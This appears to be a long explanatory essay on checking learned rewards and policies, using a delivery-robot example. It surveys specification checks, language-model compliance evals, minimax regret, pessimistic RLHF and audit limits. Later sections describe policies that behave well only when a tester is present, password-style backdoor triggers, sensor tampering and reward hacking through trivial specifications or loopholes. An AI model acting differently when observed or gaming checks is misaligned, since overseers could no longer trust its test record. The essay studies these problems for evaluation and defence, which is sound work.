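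The taxi's allowed actions also permit very bad policies. Each of the five original policies uses only allowed actions, and all five always fail at nine and ten jobs, so the worst allowed policy there has a success rate of 0. When Gross and colleagues write that the permissive combination outperformed both the individual policies and the majority vote, they are comparing its best case with the other policies' actual performance. A taxi that picked at random among the allowed actions would not be guaranteed to do better.

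A model checker can return the best policy it finds along with the probability, so someone can select the successful policy. But this requires a model of the ten-job environment, and with such a model Storm can also find the best policy without any of the five networks. The advantage of the combination is that it has only 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 in the full model, which helps when the full model doesn't fit in memory.

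### Specifications that require nothing

Passing a check tells the operator nothing about a policy if every policy would pass. Suppose the specification requires the robot to take the road whenever a box is fragile, but the environment model contains no fragile boxes. Then every policy satisfies the specification vacuously, including one that always takes the cobbles. The operator can catch this by also calculating the probability that the robot ever carries a fragile box, which would be 0 here.

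A requirement can also be too weak without being vacuous. The requirement "at most 5% broken" rules out the policy that always takes the cobbles, but a robot that never leaves the depot satisfies it.

Software engineers have the same problem with specifications for programs. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models to write specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification states what must be true of the input and what the program then guarantees about the output. The verifier proves that the program never violates the specification but doesn't check whether the specification rules anything out. A specification that guarantees only "true" therefore passes for any program. So does one whose condition on the input is "false", because no input meets that condition.

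Huang and colleagues use two safeguards during training. One gives the model a reward of zero if it writes a trivial specification of this kind. Without that rule, a trivial specification would get 0.5 for passing the verifier, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification gets 0.2, so the model might learn to write trivial ones.

The other safeguard is a set of wrong results that a good specification should reject. Huang and colleagues make these by running the program on some inputs and having a language model replace the outputs with plausible errors. Up to half of the total reward depends on the share of these wrong results that the specification rejects. In their example, a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The table compares two specifications that both pass the verifier.

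| Input | Correct result | Wrong result | "No smaller than any number in a non-empty list" | The same, plus "is in the list" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The method helps, but the specifications are still weak. On 232 programs not used in training, the largest model's specifications rejected 24% of the wrong results on average, up from 18% before training. Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the reward for passing the verifier. After this training, its specifications rejected more wrong results, but fewer specifications passed the verifier. A specification can reject wrong results by rejecting correct ones as well, so it needs to be tested on both.

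The robot's operator can test a specification in the same way, using a few policies it must reject and at least one it must accept. "At least 95% intact" rejects both the robot that always takes the cobbles and the one that stays at the depot, and it accepts the one that always takes the road. The operator has to ask the owner which policies are unacceptable. *SpecRL* treats the program's output as correct, so if the program has a bug, the method rewards a specification that describes the bug.

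### Language models as policies

Exact checking also works for a language model if its task is small enough. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state to the model in a prompt, read an action from its answer, and build the Markov chain from these actions. They tested five small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave the models no memory of earlier steps and fixed the random seed so that each model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

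One task was to cross an icy grid of 16 cells, where two moves in three slip sideways, without falling into a hole. Four of the language models had a 96 to 98% chance of falling in, compared with 18% for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, from Mistral, never fell in. But its Markov chain had only four states, and the shortest path to the goal passes through seven cells, so it can't have reached the goal either. It passed in the same way as the robot that stays at the depot, and it would have failed an "until" requirement.

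These models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores matter less than the conditions the method needs. An operator could meet those conditions by giving the dispatcher a short form with the robot's position, the state of the road and the type of box. If the dispatcher also reads customers' messages or remembers earlier trips, every possible message and history becomes a separate state, and nobody knows how probable each one is. The same is true of a chatbot, so developers test language models on a sample of situations and count how often the models comply.

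### What a sample without violations shows

Suppose a policy violates a requirement with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on a policy's violation rate after 300 trials without a violation, the same limit as for a reward model that passes 300 pairs. A policy with a higher violation rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without a violation. If there is one violation in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

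Even if a clean sample bounds the failure rate at 1%, a robot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day could still break ten boxes a day. Tightening the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more.

As with the pairs, the bound covers only conditions like those in the sample, so 300 dry days give no bound for wet days. Ten rewordings of the same prompt are not ten independent trials, because a model that complies with one will probably comply with the others. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every violation. If a grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.

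### How well language models follow their specifications

OpenAI has published results from tests of this kind. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 prompts with the help of language models to cover 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three to choose from, so the compliant answer is one haiku.

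GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, graded each response from 1 to 7, using the specification and a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five grades and counted a response as compliant if the median was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
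| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is clear, but the difference between the two best models is not. Even if the prompts were a random sample, each figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and may have favoured its own answers. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by writing compliant and non-compliant answers to every prompt and confirming that the grading notes led to the right verdict on each. These answers serve the same purpose as the wrong results in *SpecRL*.

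The test provides little evidence about any single clause, since it has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A model that complies with all three prompts for a clause could still violate that clause up to 63% of the time. The prompts are everyday text requests, with no attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how common each situation is.

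An independent test gave lower figures for older models. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each developer's own model judged answers from that developer's models against its rules, compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. A developer's models should be able to pass a test that its own model judges. But the researchers chose prompts ranging from easy ones to ones likely to expose violations, so the figures don't measure compliance in ordinary use. Each company also faced different rules.

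Some of the violations came from faults in the specification. One of OpenAI's rules required the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked the answers as non-compliant. The judges had applied the wording correctly, but a model trained to satisfy them would be less useful in such an emergency.

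Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a score of 95%, or a difference between 95% and 98%, always means much. A low score may reflect how hard a behaviour is to train, and tests can miss problems that appear only in very long conversations. Chan still wants developers to publish such results, along with what they find after release and any serious violations. He warns that publishing them could pressure developers to make their specifications vaguer or leave out the difficult parts. A company's compliance score could then rise without its models changing, so anyone who compares scores over time should also compare the specifications.

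## Deciding when several candidates pass

The owner's two constraints leave two reward models for the delivery robot, w = −2 and w = −1.2. For many choices, both models give the highest reward to the same trip, so it doesn't matter which model the operator uses. They differ on whether damaging one box to save 17 minutes is worthwhile. The time saved is worth 1.7 points, so the trade changes the reward by −0.3 if w is −2 and by +0.5 if w is −1.2. A permissive policy like the taxi's would allow both trips, but the robot still has to take one of them.

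### Three rules for one trade

Suppose the robot has three parcels. The careful trip takes 22 minutes and breaks nothing, while the fast trip takes 5 minutes and breaks one box. The robot can also stay at the depot.

| Option | Reward if w = −2 | Reward if w = −1.2 | Lowest reward | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trip | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fast trip | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
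| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest reward is highest. Here that is the careful trip. Averaging picks the fast trip, whose average reward is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the careful trip. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest. This is also the fast trip, which falls short by 0.3 if w is −2, while the careful trip falls short by 0.5 if w is −1.2.

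Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to whole policies when a user has specified the reward only in part. Let V(π, r) be the expected total reward of policy π under reward function r, and let F be the feasible set. They look for the policy that achieves

min_π max_{r∈F} [ max_π′ V(π′, r) − V(π, r) ]

If the chosen policy's maximum regret over F is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function in F is the true one. The algorithm finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over a short list of reward functions, then searches all of F for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. It adds this function to the list and repeats until the search finds no function that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The search is the slow part because it needs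 a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state.

Proponents of minimax regret consider the worst-case rule too conservative, because it can reject a policy for doing badly where every policy does badly. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether the bridge to its only customer is open. Setting out earns 0.6 if the bridge is open and −0.4 if the robot has to turn back, while staying at the depot earns 0. Under the worst-case rule, the robot never leaves. Under minimax regret it sets out, because going can fall at most 0.4 short of the best choice, while staying can fall 0.6 short. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves more generally that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and success is worth enough more than failure. Choosing by the worst case or by the highest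 average return can miss such a policy.

Applying minimax regret may also mean choosing at random. If the robot takes the fast trip five times in eight, its expected regret is 0.19 under either candidate, which is less than the 0.3 it risks by always taking the fast trip. Randomizing makes sense for an owner who cares about the total over many trips, but it is hard to explain to a customer whose box broke.

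### What can change the answer

The average depends on how many candidates of each kind the operator happened to train. With three copies of w = −2 and one of w = −1.2, the average effect of the trade falls from +0.1 to −0.1, and the robot refuses it. Averaging uses each kind's share of the pool as its probability. The fast trip is better only if the probability of w = −2 is below 62.5%, and the number of training runs provides no evidence about that probability.

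The worst-case rule depends on the zero point of each candidate's scores. Suppose we subtract 1 from every score under the candidate with w = −1.2. Its ranking of trips stays the same, but the lowest score across candidates is now −0.2 for the careful trip and 0.3 for the fast one, so the rule picks the fast trip. Subtracting a constant doesn't change choices based on averages or regrets, because it cancels in the difference between two options.

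Both rules depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards in the candidate with w = −2 would make the trade lose 0.6 under that candidate, and both rules would then reject it. All the robot's candidates value a parcel at one point, which gives them a common unit. Neural reward models have no such unit, so the operator has to choose one before comparing them.

The two survivors are only part of the feasible set, because every w below −1 fits the training trips and meets both constraints. Without a lower limit on w, the fast trip's worst case and regret are both unlimited, and the robot refuses under either rule. The owner has to supply a limit. If a box is worth at most 2.2 parcels, the largest regret is 0.5 for the fast trip and 0.7 for the careful one, so the robot takes the fast trip and breaks the box. If the limit is 3 parcels, the fast trip's largest regret rises to 1.3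 and the robot takes the careful trip. I would trust minimax regret more than the other two rules here, but only after the owner has thought about that limit.

### Measuring the loss from ambiguity

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general method for learned rewards. They object that Skalse and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity gives only a yes or a no, so an ambiguity that could cause a loss of 0.01 points fails just like one that could cause a loss of 100.

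They instead define a loss L(r, x) for each use, meaning what the operator loses by choosing x if r is the true reward function. The robust choice is the x that minimises

max_{r∈F} L(r, x)

The remaining loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use. For planning, the loss is regret, so the method is minimax regret and not the worst-case rule, even though it optimises against the worst reward function in the feasible set. For the two trips and the two survivors, the remaining loss is 0.3 if the robot can't choose at random. People usually train one reward function that fits the data and trust it, without estimating the possible loss.

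The Rob-ReL algorithm solves the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest difference M and the smallest difference m that any feasible reward function allows. It then returns the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can't be wrong by more than (M − m)/2. For the 17-minute trade, M is 0.5 and m is −0.3, so the estimate is +0.1 with an error of at most 0.4. An operator who trusted one of the two candidates could be wrong by 0.8.

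Lazzati and Metelli give an example on a simulated road where a person, Alice, values three kinds of object. The true difference between two policies was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.2 with an error bound of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward function could be off by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. In a case like this, the bound is more useful than the estimate because it shows that the operator needs to collect more feedback.

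With enough data, Rob-ReL's loss is very probably close to the smallest worst-case loss that the feedback allows. The amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. The guarantee covers finite environments in which some reward function satisfies every feedback constraint by a margin. It doesn't cover feedback from an expert whom the operator assumes to be exactly optimal, because no reward function can satisfy that constraint by a margin. The algorithm also treats each comparison as correct, so one careless answer can remove the true reward function from the feasible set. The demonstration used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it didn't test how well the method works with limited data.

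When the operator wants a reward function as the output, the robust compromise may lie outside the feasible set, so the operator should check it against the data and the constraints again.

### Pessimistic training

Developers of language models often build caution into the reward by lowering it where the candidates disagree, which they call pessimism. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways to do this are cases of one formula:

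r̃ = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) over the candidates )

A very large β gives the average reward, and a β close to 0 gives the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The fast trip, which scores 0.5 and 1.3, gets 0.82 when β is 1 and 0.75 when β is 0.5. The careful trip gets 0.8 either way, so the robot takes the fast trip when β is 1 and the careful trip when β is 0.5.

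The version with the variance is easier to estimate but can be too cautious. At β = 0.1 it gives the fast trip a score of 0.1, although both candidates give it at least 0.5. Hahami and colleagues also explain that the worst-case rule can do worse than the average when an ensemble is small or its members are alike, because it discards every score except the lowest.

Pessimism can also guide the choice among finished responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. In the robot example, data that include no damage put no lower limit on w, so choosing by a valid bound would rule out every trip that breaks a box.

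Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, build pessimism into the policy itself. Direct Preference Optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's responses often improve at first, then get worse as training continues. The new method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one copy of the model on each. Apart from a correction factor, the final probability of a response is proportional to the lowest probability any copy gives it. To produce a response, the program draws one from a single copy and keeps it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the response is under the others. Otherwise, it draws again.

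In tests with two or three copies, PEPO's win rate against the starting model rose and then held steady, while DPO's fell. Its best win rates were 76% with a Llama model and 87% with a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses badly. The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses, but their main experiments use a faster approximation that works word by word.

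The drawbacks of this caution grow as the copies disagree more. Suppose one copy of the robot's policy gives 90% to the fast trip, 5% to the careful trip and 5% to staying at the depot, and another copy swaps the first two probabilities. The lowest probability for each option is then 5%, so the robot stays at the depot a third of the time, even though both copies give that option only 5%. The program also rejects 85% of its draws. Using more copies leaves less data for each, which lowered the win rate on two of the models. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could output "I do not know" when the program finds no acceptable response within a set number of draws, but they leave that for later work.

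If no comparison includes a broken box, splitting the data can't reveal that damage matters either, so PEPO's copies may all make the same mistake, as the models in a seed ensemble do.

Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise those whose internal representation in the reward model is far from the representations of responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. They also note that any such penalty is hard to set, because a strict one prevents improvement and a weak one permits reward hacking.

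### Choosing the question

The operator needs none of these rules if the owner will say whether they would accept a broken box to save 17 minutes. A yes removes w = −2 and a no removes w = −1.2. Any saving between 12 and 20 minutes would work equally well, but both candidates predict the same answer for a saving of 10 or 25 minutes, so asking about those would not help.

Whether to ask depends on how often the choice comes up. If both candidates are equally probable, the robot gains 0.1 points on average by always accepting the trade. If it knew which candidate was right, it would accept only when the trade gains 0.5, for an average of 0.25. Asking is worth the difference, 0.15 points per trip, or a minute and a half of driving. That hardly justifies a phone call about one trip, but a call is worthwhile if the robot faces the same trade every day.

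Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for an action in some state is at least a given amount. People find this easier than naming the amount, and the operator can rephrase the question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. Regan and Boutilier choose each question by using the minimax regret solution to find the rewards whose uncertainty could most affect the loss. In their experiments, this led to near-optimal policies while much of the reward function remained imprecise.

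The best question for learning w may differ from the best question for making a decision. If w lies between −3 and −1, asking about a 20-minute saving halves the range. But if the owner says yes, w lies between −2 and −1, and the 17-minute trade is still undecided. Asking about 17 minutes decides that trade whether the answer is yes or no. The 20-minute question is more useful to an operator who expects many different trades.

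Real answers are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters accept the 17-minute trade 43% of the time if w is −2 and 62% of the time if w is −1.2, so it takes about 70 answers to tell the candidates apart with a 5% chance of error. With larger stakes, such as ten broken boxes for 160 minutes, the acceptance rates are 2% and 98%, and a single answer is usually enough. This works only if the tenth broken box matters as much to raters as the first.

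### Whether language models ask at the right time

A language model that dispatches the robot has to decide when to ask. According to *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model should act if some action is acceptable under every preference consistent with its information. It should ask if each possible preference has an acceptable action but no action suits them all. If no action meets the requirements, it should propose the permitted change to them that gives up the least. The robot's dispatcher can choose trip Y over trip X without asking, but should ask about the 17-minute trade. It should propose relaxing "never risk a box" if the only route is over the cobbles.

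They tested this with 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching people. Both puzzles in a pair have the same kind of missing information or restriction, but only one calls for asking a question or changing a requirement. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 87.2%. Astra failed to act in 14% of the cases that called for action and made the wrong decision in less than 1% of the others. For Claude, the figures were 22% and 4%.

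Some of these errors came from the way the prompt described the answer. On half of the puzzles, Li and colleagues also specified exactly what an answer must contain, which raised Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6%. Asking for evidence as well, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised it to 97.6%. The same two changes raised Claude's accuracy from 85.7% to 94.2%. An operator could have the dispatcher list the best trip under each surviving candidate before it decides whether to ask.

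The puzzles specify exactly which preferences are possible, but a real operator may not know this. The criterion also ignores how much is at stake. If breaking a box saved 19.9 minutes, the trade would lose 0.01 points under one survivor and gain 0.79 under the other. No choice is best under both, so the criterion requires asking, even though accepting the trade risks almost nothing. A sensible dispatcher would ask only if the minimax regret exceeded the loss from asking.

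### Why accuracy is a poor tie-breaker

Accuracy, the share of test pairs a reward model ranks correctly, may not be enough to choose between two models that pass every check. The robot's remaining reward models have the same accuracy on any data without damage. Even when accuracy differs, it can be a bad guide to which reward model will train a better policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training speed also depends on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses a policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model can rank everything correctly but separate the likely responses by tiny amounts, and reinforcement learning then has almost nothing to follow. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

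(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the training time is ten times higher.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model to stand in for human judgement. They compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Policies trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models with higher variance (0.31 to 0.63) but only 59 to 66% accuracy on the policy's own responses. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. All these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

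Accuracy still matters in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model makes reward hacking more likely. It matters more when the developer only picks the best of several finished responses, because a perfectly accurate reward model is then always optimal, however close together its scores are. Razin and colleagues also found that different language models learn best from different reward models, so no single ranking of reward models suits them all.

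Variance can't determine what a box is worth either. If the robot takes the fast and careful trips equally often, the variance is 0.0225 with w = −2 and 0.0625 with w = −1.2. An operator who chose the higher variance would pick w = −1.2, which trains the robot to break the box, just because it trains the robot faster. The operator should use variance only to choose between reward models that rank the trips the same way.

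### Reconciling the predictions

If the candidates predict something observable, new data can correct them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tests an algorithm for two models that give different probabilities for the same cases. The algorithm finds the cases where one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's, compares both average predictions with the actual outcomes, and shifts the model that is further off. It repeats this until the two rarely disagree. Each shift makes the corrected model more accurate, and on five standard datasets the models ended up almost identical.

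The robot's two remaining reward models predict that 57% and 38% of raters, respectively, will prefer the careful trip to the fast one. If 57 out of 100 raters prefer it, the algorithm raises the second model's prediction. But the algorithm needs enough labelled cases where the models' predictions differ, so the operator would first have to ask raters about trips with broken boxes.

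## What passing the filter does not show

Suppose the owner would not accept a broken box to save 17 minutes. That leaves only the reward model with w = −2, and the operator trains a policy on it that passes every check. Passing does not establish that the robot will keep boxes intact on any street, because tests can miss a difference between two policies, the constraints may be faulty, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the operator chose the remaining model.

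### Policies that behave alike in every test

Suppose a supervisor walked behind the robot in every test. A policy that always takes the smooth road would then pass with the same record as one that takes it only when somebody is behind the robot and takes the cobbles otherwise.

Under three assumptions, we can prove that more testing of this kind would never distinguish between certain policies with different goals. First, the tester sees behaviour in only a finite part of the situations that the policy could meet. Second, the possible policies include some that respond to a signal correlated with testing, such as the supervisor. Third, two of these policies have different goals and act identically throughout the tests but differently somewhere else. The probability of any test record is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities for each action. Both policies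 have the same action probabilities in the tests, so any given record is as likely under one as under the other, and the tester can't use it to tell them apart better than by guessing. This relation is called normative indistinguishability.

The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The result doesn't show how common such pairs are or that training tends to produce them, and it is no reason to suspect every policy that passes. The result also fails if the possible policies are simple enough. For example, three well-chosen trips determine all the weights of the robot's linear reward. But the second assumption is realistic for neural networks, because researchers have trained a small language model to behave well when given an explicit sign that it is being tested and differently without one.

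The best reply is that tests can still refute. One delivery without the supervisor is enough to remove the policy that depends on being followed. The operator can also make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. If half of all deliveries are tests, then

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference between tests and ordinary work in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the information, in nats, that the policy's observations carry about whether it is in a test. Suppose the only clue is a van that is parked outside in 55% of tests and 45% of ordinary deliveries. I is then 0.005, and the robot's behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the supervisor attends every test and no ordinary delivery, I is 0.69 and the bound allows any difference. An operator who mixes tests into the daily rounds can make I small, but not for conditions that the daily rounds don't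 yet include, such as the first snow.

### Evidence from inside the policy

The proof covers only behaviour, so the operator might still separate the two policies by looking at how they work internally. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, by the AI alignment theory group ARC, discusses a model that predicts sensor readings, which can look good because things went well or because someone tampered with the sensors. ARC has looked for training strategies that rely only on the fact that these two causes are different mechanisms. In the robot's case, a photo that shows no damage to the box at the customer's door might mean that the box is intact or that the robot photographed its undamaged side.

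Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what such evidence could add. He considers a condition that is rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car that its owner drives in a snowy region. Let ε be the probability of the condition in a test, δ its probability in use, and L the extra loss it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, anyone who estimates the average loss in use will, in the worst case, be wrong on average by at least

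(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the robot might break every wet parcel, and that one in 10,000 test parcels is wet, compared with half the parcels in a rainy city. After 1,000 tests, any estimate of the breakage rate there could still be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including a wet parcel. An operator who thinks of rain can instead wet a few parcels and test those.

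A tester who can choose the cases generally does much better. A trigger scattered at random over all possible cases is as rare in use as in the tests. A trigger can be common in use but rare in any test anyone could devise only if it depends on information the tester lacks, such as a password. Srivastava proves that such triggers are possible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

He also considers a tester with a probe, a program that reads the hidden condition from the model's internal activity. To estimate the average loss to within e, with a probability of failure of at most η, this many samples are enough:

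m ≥ 18 log(12/η) / (γ²e²)

The probe's quality, γ, ranges from 0 for a useless probe to 1 for a perfect one. For an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, a perfect probe needs about 39,000 samples, while a probe that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of input needs nearly a million.

This comparison makes the probe look better than it is, because Srivastava lets the tester with the probe take samples from actual use, which the other testers can't do. With such samples, the operator could get the same precision without a probe by delivering about 740 parcels and counting the broken ones. A probe is more useful when the dangerous cases can't be run safely or when nobody would notice the damage. But to find out how good the probe is, the operator needs known examples of the hidden behaviour, and those are missing.

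Evidence from a probe may also fail to convince other people. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that such evidence would persuade people to take strong and expensive actions. Redwood thinks it could still be useful, for example by helping people understand why an action is bad or letting developers study how to remove a problem. In the robot example, a probe reading that suggests the policy responds to the supervisor would be a good reason to send the robot out alone. If it then broke a box, the broken box would be the evidence to show the owner.

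### The cost of finding a hidden difference

Even when questions could reveal a difference, it may take too many to find it. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how many questions an auditor needs to determine which of many equally good policies a system is using.

Their construction is easy to adapt to the robot. Each trip leads through one of 1,024 alleys, chosen at random, and there are 1,024 possible policies. The first sounds the horn only in alley 1, the second only in alley 2, and so on. The horn doesn't affect the reward, so all the policies are optimal. The auditor can name any alley and learn what the robot does there, but if the horn is silent, that rules out only one policy. After n questions, the chance of identifying the right policy is at most (n + 1)/1,024, so the auditor needs 921 questions for a 90% chance.

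More generally, suppose there are M policies and any one question gets an unusual answer from at most b of them. The chance of success after n questions is then at most

(nb + 1) / M

The bound applies only if the policies earn nearly the same reward and their behaviour differs by more than a set margin. It implies a minimum of roughly M/b questions, so it rules out a short audit only if b is small compared with M.

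"Exponentially" in the title means exponentially in the number of bits needed to name a policy, which is 10 for 1,024 policies. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of policies. In Shihab and colleagues' construction, each alley is a long chain of states, so 1,024 alleys contain about 17 million states, far more than the 921 questions.

Noise means the audit needs many more observations. Suppose the robot sounds its horn at random, 52% of the time in its special alley and 50% of the time in the others. Detecting that one of the 1,024 alleys is special takes on the order of 2.6 million observations, or 160,000 if the rate in the special alley is 58%.

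An audit isn't hard just because many policies are equally good. A robot that crosses an 8 × 8 grid from corner to corner has 3,432 shortest paths, but an auditor who asks where it goes next from each square along the way knows the whole path after 14 questions. Each answer eliminates many paths, whereas a silent alley eliminates only one policy.

Giving the auditor a list of representative policies helps if it comes with a few test states that tell them all apart, because the auditor then only has to ask about those states. In Shihab and colleagues' construction, the auditor already knows all 1,024 policies and still needs almost as many questions. This contradicts their conclusion that the difficulty lies in finding the list.

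They also propose reducing the number of policies before the audit. If the developer already trusts an optimal policy, training can penalise any departure from it. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest paths, a penalty weight of 0.02 left 16 acceptable paths, 0.05 left two and 0.1 left only the trusted one. This method assumes that somebody has already audited a policy, which is the task the auditor needed help with, but it could suit an operator who wants small changes to a robot that has worked well for years.

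The robot's operator also needs to know only whether the policy breaks too many boxes, not which policy it is. If the policy breaks a box in one of the 1,024 alleys, it breaks one on about one trip in a thousand, which may be acceptable. If that rate is too high, about 3,000 random trips would probably include a broken box. An operator with the policy and a complete model of the streets can calculate the breakage rate without the questions.

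### Applying a constraint to new cases

"Damage never raises the reward" is a precise constraint once somebody has counted the damaged boxes. In the tests, the operator counted crushed boxes as damaged and perfect ones as undamaged. These examples don't settle whether a melted cake in a perfect box counts as damage. The constraint's past applications therefore don't fully determine its meaning, much as the training trips didn't fully determine w.

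Philosophers call this the rule-following problem. The best-known version comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" this person always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

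The right answer would then be 5, and every sum the person has done fits both readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presented this argument without endorsing it.

A more detailed definition of "damage" doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to apply its words too. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) attributes this point to Wittgenstein, who argued that any interpretation of a rule can be interpreted in different ways. Reiland's overview of the debate lists explicit instructions among the answers that Kripke's sceptic rejects.

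On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein replies that rules get their meaning from public practice. People learn to use a word by training, mostly agree on how to use it, and correct each other when they don't. The sceptic's argument is also too general to count against machines in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that if the argument works against words, it works equally against thoughts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what an expression means, but people also learned the word "damage" from finitely many examples.

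Ordinary cases on which sensible people disagree are a bigger problem than the sceptic's challenge, which operators don't have to answer before they deploy a robot. The reply from shared practice is also weaker in these cases. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) discusses findings by Buyl and colleagues on the comparisons used to train language models. In many of these comparisons, the written principles conflict or don't favour either response, so the annotator has to decide. Annotators disagreed even in some cases where all the relevant principles favoured the same response.

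Reinforcement learning can make this worse by searching for interpretations that nobody intended. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) warned that a highly advanced machine may find a valid interpretation that people don't approve of. For example, the robot could take a vase out of its box, carry it loose and leave the undamaged box in the van. The number of damaged boxes is then zero even if the vase breaks.

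*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity that people introduce when they write a rule from ambiguity that appears when they apply it. Changing "boxes" to "boxes and their contents" covers the vase, but the next unclear case will need another decision. Razeghi suggests recording such decisions with their reasons, as judges do, so that others can review them. The operator could keep a file that lists the melted cake as damage, with the owner's explanation, and add cases from the file to the tests.

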